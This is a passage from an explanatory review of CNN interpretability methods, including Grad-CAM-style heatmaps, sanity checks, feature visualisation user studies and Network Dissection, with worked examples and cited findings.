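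HiResCAM scored 0%, because the gradients for the disconnected cells are zero. But its heatmaps were blank over the bottom 61% of the photograph, although only the bottom 24% had no effect on the output. The pixels in between did affect it, because cells higher up in the feature maps depend on regions of the photograph that extend below them. HiResCAM correctly identified the cells the network had used, but enlarging the grid put them over the wrong pixels. Any method that stretches a coarse grid over a photograph can make this mistake, even where HiResCAM's proof applies.

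### Randomising the network

A more basic requirement is that the heatmap should change when the network does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the maps at each stage. Second, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such a network can only guess the labels of new images, so its maps should look different from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

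Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which drops negative signals as it works back to the pixels, and Guided Grad-CAM both produced almost the same picture however many layers had random weights. When the network was trained on random labels, guided backpropagation's maps changed somewhat but still marked most of a handwritten digit. Adebayo and colleagues noted that these pictures look much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a network. Guided Grad-CAM therefore can't be relied on to reveal what a network has learned, even though it had the highest correlation with occlusion in the earlier test.

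Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the result depends on the images and the task. For example, a picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A network with random weights may respond to the digit because there is nothing else to respond to, and a trained network should use the digit too. If the maps for both networks highlight the digit, that doesn't prove that the method's output doesn't depend on the network.

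Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which a trained network and one with random weights should produce different maps. In one task, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from a particular group, here the espresso. In their examples, guided backpropagation marked both objects when the network had random weights but only the espresso after training, so it passed the redesigned test. They didn't test Grad-CAM, and their evidence is mostly example pictures, but these are enough to show that guided backpropagation doesn't always ignore the network. They also worry that the test may now be so easy to pass that it can't distinguish good methods from bad ones.

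*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) concluded that the outcome of the random-weights test depends more on the network than on the explanation method. It tested four methods, again without Grad-CAM, on three networks that find objects and draw boxes around them, and scored how strongly the maps reacted to random weights. Guided backpropagation scored 7 with EfficientDet-D0 but 1 with Faster R-CNN, while all four methods scored 7 with EfficientDet-D0. The paper also notes that EfficientDet-D0 contains no ReLU steps, so guided backpropagation works there like an ordinary gradient.

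Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to how researchers measure the change in a map after randomising the network's weights. A common measure, structural similarity, is high when two maps have bright and dark pixels in the same places. Random noise gets close to the best possible result, because two noisy maps have almost nothing in common. The measure therefore favours plain gradients, which look rather like noise, over very smooth maps like Grad-CAM's. In Adebayo and colleagues' results for an ImageNet network, Grad-CAM's structural similarity was close to that of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the two methods that failed.

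Binder and colleagues also argue that randomising a network's upper layers shouldn't completely change a faithful map, because the lower layers stay intact and whatever excited them strongly will probably still matter. They compare two equally sized groups of activations, where every activation in the strong group is at least ten times as large as any in the weak group. If random weights give the strong group a positive total effect on a unit in the next layer, the weak group's effect has at most about a 3% chance of being larger. In a ResNet, shortcut connections also carry information past a randomised layer. When they randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores stayed strongly related to the original ones, so a good explanation of those scores should have stayed similar too.

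They conclude that researchers should use the test only as pass or fail, not to rank the methods that pass. This seems right, and Grad-CAM still passes. But the test is easy to pass, since random noise would also pass. In their November 2026 chest X-ray study, Chapagai and colleagues randomised the last layer of their CNN, and the correlation between the old and new Grad-CAM maps was only 0.030. The original maps clearly depended on what the network had learned, yet they were useless for telling its right findings from its wrong ones at the hospital where it was trained.

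### Confident predictions with misplaced heatmaps

Medical images are useful for finding errors in practice because specialists have outlined the relevant areas in many of them. In *endoExplain*, Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco (2026) trained networks to recognise polyps (growths on the lining of the bowel) in colonoscopy images. They set aside 1,000 images with outlined polyps and adjusted the network's scores to behave more like probabilities. From these, they selected the 172 images that the main network, an EfficientNet-B0, scored at 0.90 or higher. For each heatmap method, they counted how often the brightest point lay outside the polyp. They repeated this on the same images with nine networks in total, three training runs of each of three designs.

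| | Peak outside the polyp, main network | Range across nine networks |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 50.6% | 10.5–93.0% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 62.2% | 13.4–98.3% |
| HiResCAM | 5.8% | 2.3–65.7% |
| Fixed spot in the centre of the image | 47.1% | – |
| Random heatmap | 82.6% | – |

For the main network, Grad-CAM found the polyp no more often than a fixed spot in the centre of the image did. The fixed spot missed 18.5% of the large polyps but 76.1% of the small ones, so a method can get a high pointing score if most of the objects are big and central.

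When a heatmap's peak misses the polyp, the heatmap may have failed to show that the network used the polyp, or it may have shown correctly that the network used something else. The polyp's outline alone can't distinguish these cases, but comparing methods helps. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM explained the same scores from the same network on the same images, but their peaks missed the polyp in 50.6% and 5.8% of cases respectively. For many of these images, at least one method must therefore have been wrong about where the strongest evidence was.

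HiResCAM's proof probably doesn't apply here, so the difference between the two methods can't simply be attributed to that proof and Grad-CAM's averaging. EfficientNet-B0 ends in global average pooling and one layer of weights, so the two methods should produce identical heatmaps at the last convolutional layer. Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco say only that they used the "final convolutional block". The large difference suggests that they took the feature maps from a slightly earlier point, where neither method has a guarantee. HiResCAM's results also ranged from 2.3% to 65.7% across the nine networks, which is another reason not to treat it as generally reliable.

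The network itself may also be at fault. Of the 721 polyp images used for training, 702 showed polyps that doctors had lifted with a dyed fluid before removal, and only 19 showed ordinary ones. The outlined images all showed ordinary polyps. On a separate test set, the network recognised 98.0% of the 149 dyed polyps but only two of the six ordinary ones. All 18 of its false alarms were images of dyed tissue left after a polyp had been removed. The network seems to rely partly on dye or something associated with it. If it sometimes gave an ordinary polyp a high score because of a coloured patch elsewhere in the image, a heatmap that peaked on the patch would correctly show what the network used, but the audit would still count it as a miss.

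In the chest X-ray study, the heatmap's brightest point fell inside the radiologists' outline for only 57.5% of 520 findings. Averaging can't be responsible for the misses, because the CNN ends in global average pooling. Other radiologists, asked to mark the most representative point of each finding, placed it inside the outline for 88.8%. The CNN's heatmaps hit an enlarged heart 96.4% of the time in images from the training hospital, but a thickened lining of the lung only 5.3% of the time in images from Hanoi.

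In these misses, the network may have relied on something outside the outline, or it may not have detected the finding at all. Across all 827 outlined findings from Stanford, the hit rate was 54.1%, but it rose to 68.7% for those the network had reported. The grid may also be too coarse. It has 10 by 10 cells, each 32 pixels wide on a 320-pixel image, and the thickened lining can be much thinner than one cell.

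The most direct way to find out is to change the image and see how the network's score changes. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) combines this with two tests of location. It compares each heatmap's overlap with the outlined area to its overlap with shifted and random boxes, and checks whether the heatmap's brightest point falls inside the outlined area (the pointing game). It then covers 256 patches of the image one at a time to test whether the highlighted ones affect the output. Classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all three tests, while every medical vision-language model failed at least one. So heatmaps for some classifiers mark both the finding and the evidence the network used, but this has to be checked for each network.

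The drop in score from blanking out the highlighted pixels needs to be compared with the drop from blanking out random ones, because removing any part of an image can lower the score. In the colonoscopy audit, blanking out the pixels in the brightest fifth of the Grad-CAM heatmap lowered the network's raw score for "polyp" by 0.80 on average in the 172 high-scoring images, while blanking out the same number of pixels at random lowered it by 1.91.

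## Does a filter's picture show how the filter treats real images?

Pictures of filters are easier to test than heatmaps, because anyone can run a photograph through the network and measure the filter's activation. Researchers can ask people to predict a filter's response from its picture, then check their answers. To be worth making, a synthetic picture should also help people more than the real photographs that activate the filter most.

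### Choosing the photograph that excites a filter

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran this test on Inception-V1, a CNN also known as GoogLeNet, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They made the synthetic pictures with the activation maximisation method from *Feature Visualization*. In each trial, a participant saw two photographs, one that strongly activated a particular feature map and one of those that activated it least. Beside them were nine example images that activated the map strongly and nine that activated it weakly, either all synthetic or all real. The participant had to choose the photograph that activated the map more, so guessing would be right half the time.

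Ten people familiar with CNNs took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 feature maps. They chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthetic examples and 92% with real ones. Without any examples, they were close to 50%. When they answered correctly, they were also more confident with real examples and about 3.7 seconds faster. A second experiment with 23 people, 13 of them laypeople, used 80 feature maps and varied the number of examples:

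| Examples shown | Synthetic | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak, first experiment | 82% | 92% |
| Nine strong and nine weak, second experiment | 72% | 91% |
| One strong, second experiment | about 65% | 73% |

Experts did no better than laypeople. People did slightly better on feature maps that Borowski and colleagues or Olah and colleagues had picked for their clarity, but the difference was not significant for either type of example. Borowski and colleagues included these maps to test some sceptics' suspicion that published pictures look clear only because researchers select the best ones.

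Borowski and colleagues defend testing people on photographs, which may seem unfair when only one group has studied photographs. They argue that explanations are mainly supposed to tell us how a network treats natural images. That standard seems right to me. Supporters of synthetic pictures had claimed that not relying on natural images was an advantage, because it let the pictures isolate exactly what a unit responds to.

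The averages don't show the large differences between feature maps. For one map, four of the ten participants were right with synthetic examples and nine with real ones. For another, the numbers were reversed. Ten answers per map are too few to conclude much, but synthetic examples may sometimes show something that real ones don't.

The synthetic pictures also activated the feature maps about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. Borowski and colleagues tried stopping the optimisation once the activations matched those of real photographs, but the images had little contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful.

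### Less extreme photographs

Borowski and colleagues deliberately made the task as easy as possible by always taking the strong photograph from the top 110 of 50,000 and the weak one from the bottom 20. Nearly all photographs fall between these extremes, so the study's 82% is closer to an upper limit than to a measure of how well people understand a filter's ordinary behaviour.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, made the task harder for two networks, an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained on images paired with text. They kept the same examples but took the test photographs from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy fell almost to chance with synthetic examples. It also fell sharply with real examples, and fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles.

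A photograph at the 99th percentile still excites the unit more than 99% of photographs do, so this is a small change. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top. This is evidence against the possibility that the unit responds to one thing at the top of its range and something else slightly lower down, which would make the harder task unfair. It seems more likely that people had learned to recognise the images that excite a unit most without learning much about how it responds to others.

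Even scores on the easy task can overstate what people know about a unit, because the weak examples let them answer by elimination. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured this effect by replacing the strong examples with photographs from the middle of each unit's ranking, which reveal almost nothing about what activates it. People should then have scored at chance, 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32. But elimination can't explain all of Borowski and colleagues' results. Their participants beat chance even with a single strong example and no weak ones, and real photographs still helped more than synthetic images.

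### Predicting the effect of a change

Synthetic pictures might have a different advantage. Dogs' eyes usually appear in dogs' faces, so photographs may not show whether a filter responds to the eye or the whole face. A synthetic picture that contains only eyes would seem to show that the filter responds to the eye, and the viewer should be able to predict how its response changes when something covers the eyes.

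Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this on Inception-V1. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit, here a whole feature map, and made two copies, each with a same-sized square covering a different place. One square was placed to reduce the activation as much as possible, and the other to keep it as high as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

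Different groups of 50 online workers saw synthetic examples, real examples, a mixture of both, real examples blurred except at the most important patch, or no examples. People were right about 60% of the time without examples and 66–67% of the time with any of the four kinds. The synthetic pictures therefore helped people somewhat in working out what causes a unit to respond, but had no special advantage over the other kinds.

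Simple rules did almost as well. Choosing the copy that left more of the main object visible, without any information about the unit, was right about 63% of the time. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the participants' low scores, because two researchers who had designed the task scored only 1–6 percentage points higher than the online workers.

The squares had a fixed size and shape, so they couldn't exactly cover the feature that mattered, such as an eye. People also tended to do better when the two squares' effects on the activation differed more. A more precise intervention might therefore show a larger benefit, but the study gives no reason to expect a greater improvement for synthetic pictures than for photographs.

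### Larger and newer networks

Most work on synthetic pictures has used Inception-V1, so the results might be specific to that network. Larger networks might have units that are easier to understand, since they have more room to give each feature its own unit. The 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues tested both possibilities with 767 units from nine networks and more than 1,900 participants. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million.

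None of the newer networks had units that were easier to interpret than Inception-V1's. With real examples, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, though slightly less often for the more recent ConvNeXt and vision transformers than for Inception-V1. People did better with real examples than with synthetic ones for every network that had both. The researchers made no synthetic pictures for the transformers because they thought an important step in the available method was hard to justify.

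The synthetic pictures tended to help less in networks that classified images more accurately. This may be partly because of how the pictures were made, since researchers had tuned the method mainly on Inception-V1. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted two of the method's most important settings for each network, but not every setting. They also found that synthetic pictures worked much better for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for an ordinary one. This fits the explanation that activation maximisation goes wrong by finding static-like patterns that excite a unit, since a robust network should have fewer of them. Even for the robust network, real photographs were far more helpful.

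Elimination makes small differences between networks unreliable. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%, but when Colin and colleagues subtracted the scores people could get with uninformative examples, ResNet-50 was about 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 about 27. I still accept the broader result that newer networks are not much easier to understand, partly because a different test also suggests this.

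In that test, Colin and colleagues had people click where they thought a feature would appear in a new photograph, or describe the feature in their own words, without any options to choose from. A second network had separated the features of six vision transformers so that each feature would represent a single concept. On the clicking task, where chance is 50, the median score was 86 for ViT-B, an older model trained on labelled images. Four newer general-purpose models of similar size scored between 71 and 80.

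Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their understanding. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, the model with the lowest score on the clicking task. They saw a synthetic picture, nine real photographs and heatmaps together, so the study can't show how much the synthetic picture contributed. The answer key was itself a heatmap, though the models ranked similarly overall with a different heatmap method.

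### Comparing activations layer by layer

The network's own activations can also be used as a test. If a synthetic picture for "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) checked this for Inception-V1, using pictures of the class units in the last layer because researchers know what each of these is supposed to detect.

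For every layer, they calculated the correlation between the activations from a class's synthetic picture and those from its photographs. They then put the results on a scale set by real photographs:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{r_{\text{picture}} - r_{\text{different}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{different}}} .$$

Here $r_{\text{same}}$ is the correlation between photographs of the same class, such as two cats, and $r_{\text{different}}$ is the correlation between photographs of different classes, such as a cat and an aeroplane. A similarity of 1 means the picture resembles the class's photographs as much as they resemble each other. If two cats have a correlation of 0.50, a cat and an aeroplane 0.30, and the synthetic cat and a real one 0.32, the similarity is $(0.32 - 0.30)/(0.50 - 0.30) = 0.1$.

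The similarity was close to zero through about the first two thirds of the network. In these layers, the picture of a cat was no more similar to photographs of cats than photographs of aeroplanes or pizza were. The similarity increased in the last third. Other measures of correlation gave the same result.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these pictures don't explain how networks process natural images. Low similarity matters less in the earliest layers, which detect things like edges and colours, because a good drawing of a cat might differ from a photograph there, and even two photographs of cats may have little in common. But the low similarity continued into the middle layers, where units respond to more complex patterns. The rise in similarity in the last layers suggests that the picture may still contain features those layers associate with cats, but the picture is a poor guide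 to how the network derives those features from a photograph.

The check covers only class units. Pictures of filters in the middle of a network are harder to test this way, because nobody has a list of the photographs each filter should detect. A picture that passes the check could also still be inaccurate.

### Why a peak says little about the rest

At best, activation maximisation finds the image that excites a unit most, and knowing a function's maximum reveals very little about its other values. Geirhos and colleagues proved a version of this that holds even when the viewer has the exact images that produce a unit's maximum and minimum activations, along with both values.

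Imagine a unit that looks at a single pixel, with brightness from 0 to 1. Unit A hardly responds until the pixel is almost white, while unit B responds strongly as soon as it is slightly brighter than black:

| Brightness | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of unit A | 0 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Activation of unit B | 0 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1 |

Both units have their minimum at black and their maximum at white, so their synthetic pictures are identical. But at medium grey, unit A barely responds and unit B is almost at its maximum. A viewer can't tell from the pictures alone which unit they belong to, and a guess of 0.5 for medium grey would be wrong by 0.47 for either unit. Even a small network with ReLU steps can compute either function.

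A guess halfway between the minimum and maximum can never be wrong by more than half the unit's range. The theorem shows that no way of reading the two pictures can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general, because any rule will be wrong by at least half the range on some image for some unit with the same two pictures. The viewer can't even be sure whether a new image's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. Knowing that the network was trained in the usual way, or that the unit's response only ever rises as its inputs increase, doesn't help.

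The theorem rules out a guarantee, but people can still predict well in practice. Borowski and colleagues' participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic examples. They must have relied on something besides the pictures, probably the assumption that images which look alike to a person also produce similar activations. This assumption seems to hold for the photographs that activate a unit most strongly but fail for those that activate it slightly less, which would explain why accuracy fell so much at the 99th percentile. Nine real photographs wouldn't provide a guarantee either, since they only add a few more points near the top of the unit's activation range.

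Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its pictures mislead while its accuracy hardly changes.

### Pictures as a source of hypotheses

Supporters of synthetic pictures can reply that they never meant the pictures to be used alone. *Feature Visualization* warned that the technique would never give a completely satisfactory understanding by itself, and Olah and colleagues later recommended showing real examples alongside the pictures. Geirhos and colleagues accept much of this. They also recommend real examples and call the pictures useful for exploring a network, but they advise against using the pictures to confirm a hypothesis.

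I think the best case for synthetic pictures is that they suggest ideas people can test. Google's pictures of dumbbells with arms attached did this, and a wrong idea would have done little harm if someone had tested it. If a picture suggests that a filter responds to dogs' eyes, a researcher can cover the eyes in a hundred photographs and measure the change in activation. Even a quite unreliable picture can save time when it is tested this way.

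There is less evidence that combining the two kinds of example helps. In the 2021 study by Zimmermann and colleagues, people who saw five real examples and four synthetic ones did no better than people who saw only one kind. The task was hard with every kind of example, so a modest benefit may not have shown up. People understood one feature map much better from synthetic pictures, which suggests that combining the two kinds may help for some filters.

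### VITAL and other recent methods

Newer methods try to produce pictures that are closer to real images, in VITAL's case by matching feature statistics. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, ran pictures of ImageNet classes back through the ResNet-50 that they were meant to explain, and also asked CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, to name the class. The table includes DeepInversion, an earlier method that also uses feature statistics:

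| | ResNet-50 named the right class | CLIP named the right class |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier method from *Feature Visualization* | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% |

The older methods did surprisingly badly, given that the optimisation had tried to raise the score for the right class in the same network. It must often have raised the score for another class even more. VITAL's pictures did much better, and CLIP recognised them almost as often as it recognised real photographs.

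VITAL would probably also do well on Geirhos and colleagues' similarity check. When Görgün and colleagues plotted activations from ResNet-50's second-to-last layer for five dog breeds, the activations of VITAL's pictures fell among those of photographs of the right breed, while those of the Fourier pictures were far from those of any photographs. But VITAL works by making its pictures' activations resemble those of photographs, so a good result would mostly confirm that the optimisation had succeeded and would be weaker evidence that the picture shows what a unit responds to.

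Görgün and colleagues compared how strongly units inside ResNet-50 responded to synthetic pictures and to each unit's 50 strongest photographs. A VITAL picture excited a unit more than one of these photographs did about 56% of the time. For MACO the figure was 26%, so its pictures usually excited the units less than the best photographs did, unlike the synthetic pictures in Borowski and colleagues' study. Even the basic claim that activation maximisation finds what most excites a unit therefore needs checking for each method and network.

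VITAL also did best in a study with 58 people. Participants rated how well pictures matched a class name and how well pictures of internal units matched the photographs that excited them. They also described class pictures without being told the class. The descriptions are the most informative, because participants had no label to guide them. The ratings for internal units are less convincing, because VITAL builds its pictures from real image patches that excite the unit. VITAL again did best in a further test where people chose between options, which followed earlier studies including the one on covered photographs.

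These results make VITAL a clear improvement on older synthetic pictures. But anyone who makes a VITAL picture of an internal unit already has real examples, so the picture is worth the effort only if it shows something that those examples don't.

Zhou and colleagues, who developed EnergyDPS, argue that real examples are misleading too. If researchers select photographs above some activation threshold, many may be only just above it, and a small change in the threshold can change which photographs they see. These are good reasons to look beyond the top few photographs. The four people and two AI models who rated EnergyDPS's pictures as clearer than MACO's also described the pictures, and their descriptions agreed slightly more for EnergyDPS. However, the raters saw only generated pictures, and nobody asked them to predict how a feature would respond to a new photograph.

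## Why does neither picture say what was seen and how much it counted?

Even if a heatmap marked exactly the evidence that a network used, and a filter picture showed exactly what the filter responds to, a person looking at both would not know which properties of the image decided the classification, or by how much. Neither picture identifies the properties, largely because of how networks store concepts. The amounts are missing because Grad-CAM computes a number for every channel and then adds the results.

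### One place, many properties

A blue grosbeak's colour, feather texture and outline all fall within the same few cells of a 14 by 14 grid. If the heatmap is bright there, the network may have used any of them. A network that relies on colour should do worse on a black-and-white photograph, while one that relies on outline may not. A sharper heatmap would help only with the outline, because a feather's colour and texture occupy the same pixels. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, distinguish the part of an image a network uses from the features it detects there, much as Colin and colleagues did.

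The missing information is in the network. At each cell, the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 activations, one per filter, and some filters may respond to blue and others to feathers. Filter pictures ought to show what each filter responds to, but a person still has to put each picture into words.

A filter's name is also misleading if the filter responds to more than one thing. *Explanatory Graphs for CNNs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a filter that responds to both the head and the neck of a horse. Activation maximisation may show only one of the two, as with the unit for human and lion faces. Someone who sees only a head and labels the filter "head" will misread every photograph in which the neck activated it.

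Polysemantic filters respond to things that seem to have even less in common. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) found one GoogLeNet filter that responds to horses and dogs, and another that responds to white ellipsoids and jets. The body of a jet is roughly a white ellipsoid, so some of these filters may have a single description that nobody has thought of. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) show an AlexNet filter that responds to sheep, horses and cows, and suggest that it detects the torsos of farm animals. They add that people may not be able to interpret what a filter's responses have in common.

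### Scoring a filter against labelled concepts

Network Dissection replaces a person's impression of a filter with a measurement. Bau and colleagues combined several collections of labelled images into one called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, object parts, objects and scenes. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels. The procedure for one filter is:

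1. Run all the images through the network and find the cut-off that only 0.5% of the filter's activations exceed.
2. Enlarge each feature map to the size of its image and mark the pixels above the cut-off.
3. For each concept, count the pixels that are both marked and labelled with the concept, and divide by the number that are either.
4. Give the filter the name of the concept with the highest score, as long as that score is above 0.04.

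The score is called intersection over union. With $M_k$ for the pixels that filter $k$ marks in an image and $L_c$ for the pixels labelled with concept $c$, both counted over all the relevant images, it is

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|} .$$

If a filter marks 100 pixels, the label "dog" covers 100, and the two share 8, the overlap is 8/192 of their combined area, or 0.042, which is enough for the filter to count as a dog detector. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) calls this threshold surprisingly low and notes that only a small fraction of filters pass it, even in ResNet.

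The cut-off in step 1 explains part of this. If a filter marks 0.5% of the pixels and the concept covers 5%, the score can't exceed 0.1 even when every marked pixel is correct. A filter with a low score can also be a useful detector. In a VGG-16 trained to recognise scenes, Bau and colleagues (2020) found a filter that scored only 0.09 for aeroplanes, but its highest activation alone separated ImageNet's two aeroplane classes from the others with a balanced accuracy of 85.6% (guessing would give 50%). The threshold is therefore more reasonable than it looks, but passing it is weak evidence that a filter responds only to the concept it is named after.

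The 512 filters in the last convolutional layer of that network matched 93 concepts: 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Several concepts matched more than one filter. The researchers counted these matches using the top 1% of activations and a program that outlines concepts automatically.

People did not always agree with the automatic labels. The 2017 study tested this on AlexNet filters that people had been able to interpret. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. One filter that people had described as "horizontal lines" was automatically labelled "crosswalk".

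The name given to a filter can also depend on the activation cut-off. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, describe two filters that match paintings and horses at the usual cut-off. At a looser cut-off, the best label for both is "brown". Zhang, Wang and colleagues object that the method ignores everything below the top 0.5% of activations. People showed much the same weakness when they tried to predict a filter's response to less extreme photographs.

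Still, the names given to filters aren't arbitrary, because single filters match nameable concepts much better than random mixtures of filters do. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 filters in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with random mixtures of them. The mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts, even though they preserved all the information and a network can classify equally well with them.

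### Concepts spread over several filters

Although single filters do better than random mixtures, a well-chosen combination usually does better still. For each concept, Fong and Vedaldi trained one weighted combination of filters to outline the concept in an image and another to detect whether it was present. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, the combination did at least as well as the best single filter for 75.7% of concepts in outlining and 88.1% in detection. Most of the exceptions were concepts with few training examples or very small objects.

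Outlining concepts worked best with 8 filters for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 (half the layer) for colours. Many filters also served several concepts. In the first layer, about 15% of filters were each the best single choice for at least 20 concepts.

In many photographs of dogs, the best single filter for "dog" never activated above the cut-off. Someone who had named it "dog" after seeing the images that activated it most strongly might conclude that the network had missed the animal, even though other filters had responded to it. So there may be no good answer to which concept a filter represents, however clear its picture is.

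A network doesn't necessarily use a concept that researchers can read from its filters. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* makes this objection to Network Dissection, and asks whether removing the matching filters would affect the network. Bau and colleagues had reported such a test in 2020. The four filters whose individual removal most damaged the recognition of ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. When all four were set to zero, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the 20 filters most important for ski resorts reduced it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but accuracy over all 365 kinds of scene fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

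This is good evidence that the network uses those filters to recognise ski resorts. But the result is a fall in accuracy averaged over many photographs, so it doesn't show how much the snow in one photograph contributed to its score for "ski resort".

### Three reasons for the same brightness

Suppose that two filters do have reliable names, "blue" and "crest", and that both have an activation of 4 at the same cell, on a bird's head. Three quite different pairs of channel weights give the same heatmap value:

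| Channel weights (blue, crest) | From blue | From crest | Heatmap value | Value without the crest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 4 | 3.6 |
| 2, −1 | 8 | −4 | 4 | 8 |

In the top row, colour and crest matter equally. In the middle row, the decision depends almost entirely on colour. In the bottom row, the crest counts against the class, perhaps because it is typical of another blue bird, but the colour outweighs it. Removing the crest would halve the value in the top row, barely change it in the middle row and double it in the bottom row. A viewer who sees only the 4 can't tell which would happen.

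The same problem is much larger in a real network. In VGG-16, 512 channel weights go into a heatmap of only 196 cells, so there are at least 316 independent ways to change the weights for a given photograph without changing the heatmap. Even someone with all the feature maps could not recover the weights from the heatmap.

Cancellation like that in the bottom row may be common. In *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, Shu (2026) traced each channel of four CNNs back to the pixels and combined the resulting images using the classifier's weights. The positively weighted channels together gave an image of the whole scene. So did the negatively weighted ones, with a similar share of foreground. Adding the two images cancelled much of the shared background, so the sum was concentrated much more on the bird or pet. Shu had trained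 the procedure to make the channel images add up to the original photograph, which may have encouraged each one to contain the whole scene. But the trained part could adjust only the contrast and brightness of each signal, so it couldn't draw the scene by itself.

### What ReLU and rescaling remove

ReLU makes dark cells ambiguous as well. If both activations are still 4 but the weights are 2 and −3, the sum is −4 and ReLU turns it into 0. Weights of 1 and −1 also give 0, and so does a cell where neither filter responded. A dark cell may therefore contain evidence against the class, equal evidence for and against it, or no evidence.

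Rescaling makes weak and strong heatmaps equally bright, so viewers can't use brightness to compare two classes or two photographs. According to Eshghi and colleagues, a later method called CAPE rebuilds the map as probabilities so that the contributions of regions can be compared across classes. ScoreCAM++, another later method, changes the rescaling within a single map because the usual version can hide differences between important and unimportant activations.

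All of this loss is avoidable. Before drawing the heatmap, a program could multiply each channel's weight by the sum of that channel's activations and print the ten largest results, with almost no extra computation. In a network with a pooled classifier, these would be the channels' exact contributions to the score. A filter picture is made without any such number, so it looks the same whether the filter's weight for the class is 2, −1 or 0, and whether or not the filter responded to the photograph.

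Zhou, Bau and colleagues came close to supplying both names and amounts. They trained a linear classifier on features from a ResNet, then ranked the named filters for each photograph by weight times activation. For a picture that the classifier labelled "gardening", the top filters detected a person, an arm, a plate and a potted plant. For another gardening picture, which the classifier mislabelled "cutting vegetables", one filter had detected the ground as a table. Zhou and colleagues used the products only to choose which filters to show, and didn't report each filter's share of the score, although the products add up to that score.

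### Dividing the score among the channels

In networks like VGG-16, Grad-CAM's numbers don't add up to the score, so printing them wouldn't be enough. Several methods try to correct this. Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*, wanted the weights to have two properties as far as possible. Conservation means that the contributions of all the feature maps add up to the class score. Sensitivity means that each map's contribution equals the fall in the score when that map is removed. Their method, XGrad-CAM, averages the gradients over each map but gives more influence to cells with higher activations:

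$$\alpha_k^c = \sum_{i,j} \frac{A^k_{ij}}{\sum_{m,n} A^k_{mn}} \, \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} .$$

Multiplying this weight by the map's total activation gives the sum of each activation times its own gradient. Fu and colleagues proved that in CNNs with ReLU, these products add up to the class score at any layer once a bias term is included.

A heatmap's cell values can add up to the score even when individual cells are wrong. The earlier map has activations of 4 in the top-left cell and 1 in the bottom-right cell, with gradients of −1 and 3. The products are −4 and 3, so the score is −1, apart from a constant. XGrad-CAM's weight is −1 divided by the total activation of 5, or −0.2, which gives cell values of −0.8 and −0.2. These add up to −1, whereas Grad-CAM's 2 and 0.5 add up to 2.5. But XGrad-CAM gives the bottom-right cell a negative value even though that cell raised the score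 by 3. Any method with a single weight per map has this problem.

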